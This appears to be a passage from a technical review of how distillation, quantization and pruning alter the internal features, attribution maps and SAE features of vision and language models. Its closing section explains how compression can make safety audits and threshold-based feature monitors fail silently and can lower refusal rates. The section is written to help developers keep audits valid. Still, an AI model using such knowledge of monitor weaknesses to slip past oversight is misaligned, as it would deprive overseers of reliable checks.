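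| Training | Object detectors | Scene detectors | All detectors | Unique detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 146 | 41 | 275 | 162 | 69.9% |
| Label smoothing | 107 | 45 | 219 | 153 | 70.1% |
| Distillation | 155 | 74 | 312 | 166 | 70.8% |
| Distillation from a network of the same size | 173 | 46 | 316 | 169 | 70.6% |

Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the others equally. For a picture of a Border collie, "seat belt" gets as much as "German shepherd". A teacher network gives "German shepherd" more, so its outputs contain information about which classes are similar. Han and colleagues argue that a student trained on this information learns what dogs have in common, so its units cover the whole object instead of small parts or the background.

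Han and colleagues tested this by changing the temperature T, a number that divides the teacher's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If two classes have scores of 4 and 2, the first is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second at T = 1, but only e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 times at T = 4. For a teacher trained with label smoothing, a higher temperature passes on more information about similar classes. As they raised the temperature from 1 to 4, the students had more concept detectors but lower accuracy, so having more detectors doesn't simply reflect higher accuracy.

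The breakdown by type fits their explanation less well. Ordinary distillation produced a net gain of 37 detectors. Scene detectors increased by 33 and object detectors by only 9, while detectors for parts and materials became fewer. Han and colleagues suggest that the units had spread to cover some of the background as well as the object. The number of unique detectors, which is closer to the score in the original Network Dissection study, rose by only 4, so most of the additional detectors repeated concepts that other units already detected.

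Distillation from a network of the same size worked at least as well as distillation from a larger one, so the benefit seems to come from better training targets rather than compression. Han and colleagues did not compare the students with their larger teachers, so the results don't show how many recognisable features are lost when a small network replaces a large one.

In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) trained 20 ResNet-18 students, 20 ResNet-18 networks without a teacher and 20 ResNet-152 teachers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. From the last hidden layer of every network, teachers included, they took the 50 directions along which activations varied most. They then grouped directions that behaved alike in different networks and counted each group as one feature.

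Students and teachers shared 170 features, compared with 96 for teachers and the networks trained alone. An image activated about 60 features in the students and 59 in the teachers, but 71 in the networks trained alone. The students had fewer features that were active on only a handful of images. Distillation therefore transferred some of the teacher's internal organisation, although it trained the students only on the teacher's outputs and the correct labels. Kang and Kim did not test whether people could name any of the features, and a direction of high variation can easily mix several concepts.

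### What distillation does to attribution maps

Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, measured how well students' attribution maps match object outlines, using the same two scores as Cassano and colleagues. Their main student was a ResNet-34 already trained on ImageNet, which they trained further with a ResNet-152 teacher. The loss was

L = (1 − α)L_labels + αT²L_teacher

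where α sets how much the teacher counts relative to the correct labels, and T is the temperature.

At T = 4 and α = 0.1, accuracy rose by about 1% relative to the original ResNet-34, and the share of Grad-CAM heat on the object rose by 4%. At α = 0.9, accuracy fell by 2.3% and all four map scores got worse, one by 27%. Raising T from 4 to 10 made much less difference than raising α from 0.5 to 0.9.

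Czufarow and Babin conclude that distillation passes on which parts of an image a teacher network uses more readily than it passes on the fine detail. They base this on Guided Grad-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM that shows individual pixels. The share of Guided Grad-CAM heat on the object fell in all five settings, by about 8% even in the best ones. But the method's rank score rose by about 5% in two of the settings, so the fine detail did not get worse by every measure. The maps were poor anyway, with less than 10% of ordinary Grad-CAM heat falling on the labelled object.

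The effect of distillation also depended on the student's architecture. In a second set of experiments, a small vision transformer improved on all the map scores after distillation, and its accuracy rose from 74.6% to about 81%. Convolutional students gained no accuracy, and the fine detail of their maps generally got worse. For ResNet-34, the choice among three very different teachers had little effect on the map scores. A distilled network's explanations therefore seem to depend more on its own architecture than on what its teacher learned.

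### Quantization

Lowering the precision of a network's weights can change which parts of an image influence its answer. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, reduced the weights of five convolutional networks to 8 bits and to 4 bits without retraining. The networks had two simple tasks, telling pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles.

They compared the attribution maps of the original and quantized networks, using Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, records how the network's answer changes, and fits a linear formula that estimates each region's importance. The table shows the correlation between the maps from before and after quantization.

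| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The effect varied more between networks than between 8 and 4 bits. DenseNet161 hardly changed, while EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps had little in common with the originals even at 8 bits. Rabbi and colleagues cite an earlier study that also found EfficientNet-B0 highly sensitive, although that study's networks had adapted to low precision during training. They attribute the differences between networks to design, in particular DenseNet's many connections between layers, but did not test this by changing one design feature at a time. They report that accuracy fell only marginally,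 but do not give each network's accuracy.

Quantization can change a map without making it worse. Rabbi and colleagues removed the regions that a map ranked highest and recorded the network's confidence, then started from a blurred image and restored the same regions. If the map is good, confidence falls quickly in the first test and rises quickly in the second. They subtracted the average confidence in the first test from that in the second. For EfficientNet-B0 with Grad-CAM, the difference was 0.24 before quantization and 0.29 at 4 bits, so the new maps identified influential regions at least as well as the old ones. Perhaps any one of several parts of an image is enough for such easy tasks. A network can recognise a bicycle from its wheels or its frame, and a small change in the weights may alter how much it relies on each.

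Some of the original maps were also too poor to compare against. For MobileNetV2 with LIME, the difference was only 0.06 at full precision, compared with 0.43 for VGG19. A low correlation with a map that barely identified the influential regions is weak evidence that the network's reasoning changed.

On images that the original network classified correctly and the quantized one did not, the average correlation between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps was negative for every network tested. Rabbi and colleagues take this to mean that the errors come with a shift to different visual evidence. But if each map was computed for its own network's answer, one might show the evidence for pizza and the other the evidence for steak. That evidence would be in different parts of the image even if both networks had the same features.

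The toy model predicted that rounding would damage overlapping features first. Attribution maps can't test this, because they combine many units into one picture. A better test would be to run Network Dissection on the same network at 32, 8 and 4 bits. Each unit keeps its place, so researchers could compare the same unit across versions.

### Pruning guided by explanations

All of these pruning experiments chose weights or units without regard to what they represent. Researchers can instead use an explanation of the network to decide what to remove. *Pruning by Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi et al., 2024) improved a method based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's answer and scores each internal unit by its contribution. If an answer has a score of 10 and two units in the last layer contributed 7 and 3, each passes its share back to the units that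 activated it. Researchers can then remove the parts of the network with low scores.

Hatefi et al. tuned the technique's settings for pruning. They removed more of VGG, ResNet and vision transformer models than earlier work had while keeping high accuracy on ImageNet. They used the explanations to compress the models and judged the result by size and accuracy. A unit with high relevance may be polysemantic, and keeping it doesn't make the network easier to understand.

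Merkle and colleagues review several attempts that come closer to selecting units for their meaning. One group made feature visualisations of every unit, judged over half of the units to be repetitive or uninformative, and removed units whose pictures had similar colours and textures. Another group removed units that responded to redundant visual patterns, aiming to make the network both smaller and easier to explain. Removing duplicates leaves a person with fewer units to examine. But Geirhos and colleagues showed, using manipulated networks, that similar pictures are not enough to establish that a unit is redundant.

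PruneGrad chooses a different set of units to keep for each image. About half of the units could be removed without changing the output, while removing more than 80% changed it substantially. The attribution maps became more accurate on several tests. But the full network has to stay in memory because the next image uses different units, so this isn't compression in the practical sense.

Pruning can also target features that a network shouldn't use, such as a watermark that appears on pictures of one class. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a method called Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization. Researchers run clean images through the network and record how active each unit is. They then multiply each unit's output by a permanent factor between 0 and 1, close to 1 for active units and close to 0 for inactive ones. A watermark detector stays inactive on clean images, so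 it loses its influence even if nobody knew it was there. A detector for something legitimate but missing from the clean images would lose its influence too. The method doesn't test whether people can recognise what the remaining units detect.

Other researchers have pruned networks separately for each visual category, leaving a smaller circuit for each one. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the circuits needed a median of 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of category selectivity. With about 13% of the connections, they reached a median of 188% of that score. The researchers suspect that the full network contains competing pathways that suppress one another. If so, part of the circuits' selectivity appears only when those pathways are removed, and the circuits' scores would overstate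 how clearly the full network separates the categories. Some pairs of circuits shared less than 1% of their connections and others more than 99%, so pruning for one category can remove nearly all the connections another needs or almost none of them.

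## What compression does to the features of language models

Developers often quantize or prune a language model before deploying it. To study how this affects the model's features, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which give them a list of features to track from the original model to the compressed one.

One design uses the original model's SAE, unchanged, on both the original and compressed models. Researchers run the same text through both, convert the activations into feature strengths with the SAE, and compare each feature's strength in the two models token by token. This shows whether the original features still respond as before, but it cannot reveal features that only the compressed model has.

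In the other design, researchers train a new SAE on the compressed model and match its features to the old ones by direction. This can reveal new features. But an SAE's features also depend on its random seed, so a missing match may not be due to compression.

### Rounding the weights of Gemma-2-2B

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a fixed SAE and measured each feature's correlation with itself:

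c = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²)

Here xₜ is the feature's strength on token t in the original model, yₜ is its strength in the compressed model, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A feature "survives" if c is above 0.9, is "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and is "damaged" below 0.5. Suppose a feature has strengths of 0, 0, 4 and 8 on four tokens. If compression changes them to 0, 4, 2 and 6, then c = 0.67 and the feature is degraded. If compression instead halves every strength, giving 0, 0, 2 and 4, then c = 1, because correlation ignores scale.

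Duan rounded each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, whose range depends on the largest weight leading into the same output. The table gives the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Duan measured perplexity on separate blocks of 256 tokens and, for the milder settings, also on overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens.

| Bits per weight | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Perplexity, short blocks | Perplexity, long windows |
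|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% | +0.8% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% | −6.5% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% | −3.5% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% | – |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% | – |

Feature survival falls steadily with precision, but perplexity does not rise steadily. At 7 bits the model predicts text better than the original, although 18.7% of its features have degraded. The improvement recurred in five random samples of the text. Duan suggests that slight rounding may act like the noise that engineers sometimes add to make a model more robust, but did not test this. The original model's perplexity was very high, at 459 on short blocks and 46 on long windows. These figures are a poor guide to Gemma's normal performance, and small changes in them may mean little.

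The survival figures also depend on Duan's choice of cut-off and layer. In the smaller model, Pythia-70M, at 6 bits, 80% of features survived with a cut-off of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. The layer mattered even more. In the same model, 99.95% of features survived in layer 2 but only 62% in layer 4, perhaps because rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Deployed models often use quantization methods that choose the rounded values more carefully, so the 12.4% survival figure at 4 bits may be too low for them.

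### Which features are fragile

Duan also pruned the smallest 16% of Gemma's weights, which raised perplexity by 6%, roughly as much as rounding to 6 bits did. Of the features, 48.7% failed to survive rounding and 61.4% failed to survive pruning. Nearly every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. The number that failed under both methods, divided by the number that failed under either, was 0.79, and the highest value possible with these failure rates is also 0.79. It would have been about 0.37 if the two methods had damaged features independently.

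A feature's peak strength in the original model was the best single predictor of whether it survived. In Gemma at 6 bits, 5% of the features in the weakest quarter survived, compared with 92% in the strongest quarter. This explains why such different methods harm the same features. Both methods disturb the activations a little everywhere, which obscures weak signals more easily than strong ones.

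### Damage that the output hides

Perplexity can stay level while parts of the network deteriorate, because other parts compensate. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads find the right name and raise its score. In Pythia-410M, they crudely rounded ten of these heads to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution to Mary's lead over John fell by 1.70 points, but the lead itself fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the network made up the other 1.16.

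Part of the compensation comes from heads that normally hold down the predicted name's score. When the signal for "Mary" weakens, these heads suppress the score less. Larger models have less of this suppression to lift. Gupta and colleagues switched off enough heads to remove 0.5 points from the lead in six Pythia models. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of it, while the largest, with 12 billion, remained 0.38 points down. A compression setting that looks harmless in a small model may therefore harm a large one. The evidence comes mainly from one artificial task.

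### Matching the features of pruned models

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) used the retrain-and-match design on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B to compare two ways of choosing which weights to remove. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.3 on an input that is usually about 10, and a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually about 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.3 weight, which changes the unit's sum by about 3. Wanda compares the products, 3 and 0.5, and removes the 0.5 weight, which changes the sum by only about 0.5.

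Two features counted as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With 30% of the weights removed, 79% of Gemma 2's features had a match after Wanda pruning and 21% after magnitude pruning. For Gemma 3, the figures were 67% and 52%.

Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda also consistently preserved the models' predictions better, but their table contradicts this for Gemma 3. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 64. Removing 20% of the weights raises it to 94 with magnitude pruning and 286 with Wanda. At 30% the figures are 333 and 822, and at 40% they are 4,472 and 9,315. Wanda does better only from 50% onwards, where both versions are useless. If the table is correct, Wanda kept more features in Gemma 3 while doing more harm to its predictions. Most of the pruned Gemma 3 models were too damaged to deploy. Llama with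 30% of its weights removed by Wanda is a more realistic case, since its perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9.

Most surprisingly, rarely active features survived compression far better than frequently active ones. The table compares the rarest fifth of the features with the most frequent fifth.

| Model | Pruning | Rarest fifth matched | Most frequent fifth matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
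| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

Borobia and colleagues propose that frequent features share many weights, while rare features depend on their own weights, which pruning is less likely to remove.

### A shared starting point

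The SAEs themselves may account for much of this pattern. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same unpruned model with different seeds, only about 1–4% of the features matched, yet 50–80% matched between SAEs for the original and the lightly pruned model. The higher figure is more likely due to the seed, since the comparisons between original and pruned models all used seed 0 and both SAEs therefore probably began with the same random directions. The researchers instead take the gap as proof that the matches reflect the models and not chance, but pruning can hardly make a model more similar to the original than the original is to itself.

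A shared start would make rare features especially likely to match. These are TopK SAEs, and training mainly adjusts the features that are active on the current input. A rarely active feature gets few adjustments and may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs. The two copies would then match even if neither had much to do with the model. Comparing the original model's SAE from seed 0 with the pruned model's SAE from seed 1 would test this, but the paper does not report that comparison.

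Duan's results partly agree, and they do not have this problem because they involve only one SAE. Frequently active features were more fragile than less frequent ones under both rounding and pruning, and rarer features tended to survive better once Duan controlled for how strongly features activate. This supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Duan excluded every feature active on fewer than about one token in a thousand, which was 56% of Gemma's 16,384 features. The excluded features could easily include one for some unusual and dangerous behaviour.

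Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features matter more to the model's output. They removed features one at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the 100 best-matched features and 0.696 for the 100 worst-matched, and no other comparison differed by more than 1.2%. They conclude that survival is unrelated to causal importance.

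However, the test may be unable to detect a link. To remove a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. If they compared the result with the untouched model, as their description suggests, every measurement also includes the SAE's reconstruction error. Removing one feature out of thousands should rarely change the output by as much as 0.7, so reconstruction error probably accounts for most of both averages.

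### Reusing an SAE on a pruned model

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so a team that already has one for the original model would like to keep using it after compression. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda and compared the original models' SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. In the residual stream of Gemma's layer 12, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations and the new one explained 88.3%. The gap was larger for the MLP output, where the old SAE explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%.

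The old SAE was often better for interventions. One test changes a single fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and checks that other facts stay the same. For cities and countries at the MLP output, the old SAE scored 0.55 and the new one 0.19. The researchers conclude that retraining may be unnecessary. But they did not train their own SAE on the unpruned model, so their training method may explain the new SAEs' poor scores. The paper also treats more feature absorption as an improvement, although absorption is a fault. When less absorption is counted as better, the new SAE does worse than the old on one absorption score and much better on the other.

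A year later, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explained when an old SAE should keep working. If pruning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, an input x changes the layer's output by ΔWx. They call the average squared length of this change the perturbation energy, ε². Their bound on the SAE's error is equivalent to

e′ ≤ e + (1 + L)ε

where e and e′ are the SAE's root-mean-square errors before and after pruning, and L limits how strongly the SAE's output can react to a change in its input. In the example of a unit with two weights, magnitude pruning causes a squared change of about 9 and Wanda one of about 0.25. A third method, SparseGPT, also takes into account which inputs tend to occur together.

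The table gives averages over all layers of Gemma-2-2B, again with half the weights removed.

| Measure of the old SAE | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Variance explained | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Removing a false association | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Disturbing one concept but not others | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

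The first row compares predictions with and without the SAE, on a scale that makes most losses look small. Its value barely changes after magnitude pruning, while the value in the last row falls by 71%. Reconstruction scores can therefore stay good when interventions on the same features no longer work. In a more extreme case from Borobia and colleagues, a published SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained in a Gemma 3 model whose perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020.

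The theory fits only part of the evidence. It correctly predicts that magnitude pruning does the most harm, but it also predicts that SparseGPT does less harm than Wanda, whereas Wanda did slightly better on most measures. The middle layers were damaged most, even though their own perturbation energy was the lowest. Gupte and colleagues suspect that changes in earlier layers carry through to these.

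### Vision-language models

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compared original and compressed models by training one SAE on both at once. This type of SAE, called a crosscoder, has a single list of features but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. The researchers applied it to the image-processing parts of BLIP-VQA and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures.

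After Wanda pruning at 50%, the original and compressed versions of BLIP-VQA shared 98% of their features, but the average cosine between a feature's directions in the two versions was only 0.10. After quantization to 4 bits, they shared 64% of their features, with an average cosine of 0.69. The contrast was similar but weaker in LLaVA. Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps features but rotates them, while quantization replaces some features and leaves the directions of the others roughly unchanged.

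A cosine of 0.10 means that the two directions are almost at right angles, so a later layer that reads the old direction would receive little of the feature. Yet the pruned BLIP-VQA still answered 40.8% of the questions in one benchmark correctly, compared with 47.5% before pruning, which seems unlikely if its features had really moved that far. The crosscoder also had to learn at least 3,072 features from about 470 training images, and between 24% and 86% of its features were never active, depending on the settings. These results are best treated as preliminary.

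### Distilled models

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, which has twelve layers. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) applied GPT-2's SAEs to both models. It paired layers at the same relative depth and calculated a survival score from each feature's correlation between the two models. The score was about 0.53 in the middle and late layers. The features that persisted were about half as strong in DistilGPT-2 as in GPT-2. In one early pair of layers, almost no features survived.

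They also tested two well-studied circuits. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The late heads that find the right name had no working counterpart in the smaller model. The other circuit completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. DistilGPT-2 did this 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2.

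The second circuit depends on head 1 in GPT-2's layer 9, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a head in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 with nearly the same attention pattern. They describe this as the student model moving the mechanism into its fewer layers. But DistilGPT-2 started training with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, and the matching head is also number 1, so the student may have inherited it. A small model trained from random weights might not have developed such a similar head.

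Ordinary distillation doesn't require the student to reproduce the teacher's circuits. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training objective that aligns chosen parts of the student with the corresponding circuits in the teacher. Students trained this way outperformed students trained on outputs alone. If researchers already understand a circuit in the teacher, this training could let them apply the same explanation to the student.

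### What people think of a quantized model's explanations

In the only experiment here with human raters, people judged what models wrote rather than their internal features. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, asked Qwen2.5 models to explain their answers in words and to produce counterfactual examples, which are small edits to a text that would change the answer. People rated the results from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and coherence. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which describes a study with the same design, reports 48 raters.

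Wang and colleagues compared models of three sizes with three quantized versions of each. The full-precision model received the higher average rating in 31 of the 36 comparisons, and all five exceptions came from the two larger models. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the trustworthiness rating of its written explanations fell from 3.47 to about 3. A highly rated explanation may still be unfaithful, because people can trust a fluent account that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

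The same study also examined the 300 MLP units in the 7-billion-parameter model that contributed most to recalling certain facts. Their average contribution fell after quantization, especially in the last layers. Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen units with high scores before quantization and kinds of fact that the quantized models recalled less well.

### Survival is not interpretability

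All the survival scores measure whether a feature has stayed the same, not whether people can understand it. Suppose a feature is active on French text, which makes up 1% of the tokens, and after compression it is also equally active on Spanish text, which makes up another 1%. Its correlation with the original feature is then 0.70, so it counts as degraded, but "French or Spanish" is about as easy to recognise as "French". A polysemantic feature that mixes citations with Korean text can survive with a correlation of 1 and still be confusing.

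A compressed model might also lose one recognisable feature and gain another, as Frankle and Bau's pruned image classifiers did. Experiments with a fixed SAE cannot count such replacements. The retrain-and-match design could, but Borobia and colleagues did not have people or a language model describe the new features. So a survival rate of 51% doesn't mean that 49% of the recognisable features are gone. None of these experiments shows whether compressed language models are harder to interpret.

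### Audits of a model that nobody deploys

Whether a feature survives compression matters a great deal for a safety audit. Suppose auditors examine a full-precision model and rely on ten features, and the developer then deploys a 7-bit version. If each feature independently had an 81.3% chance of surviving, the rate in Gemma-2-2B, all ten would survive only about 13% of the time. Strongly active features would survive more often, and at 8 bits the chance of all ten surviving would be about 91%.

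A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed threshold can fail even when a feature's strengths before and after compression are perfectly correlated. If the threshold is 5 and compression halves the feature's strength from 8 to 4, the alarm no longer sounds, although the feature still responds to the same text. Interventions need a separate check, because after magnitude pruning, switching off the features for one concept might no longer affect that concept, or might disturb others.

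Compression can also change a model's behaviour. Elluru and colleagues gave a larger LLaVA model harmful requests. The original refused 39.0% of the time, the 4-bit version 33.9%, and a version with half its weights pruned 22.0%. The pruned version did not comply more often, but 22.0% of its answers were incoherent. Counting only harmful answers would have made it look slightly safer than the original. The crosscoder experiment used a different model, so these results don't link the drop in refusals to any change in features.

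Developers can check much of this without repeating the whole audit. They can run the same inputs through the original and compressed models, compare the particular features that the audit relied on, reset any alarm thresholds and repeat the important interventions. Perplexity, average reconstruction scores and checks on a smaller model from the same family can't replace these tests. The tests can't find a dangerous feature that exists only in the compressed model. To find one, auditors have to examine the compressed model itself, and repeat the examination for each version the developer releases.
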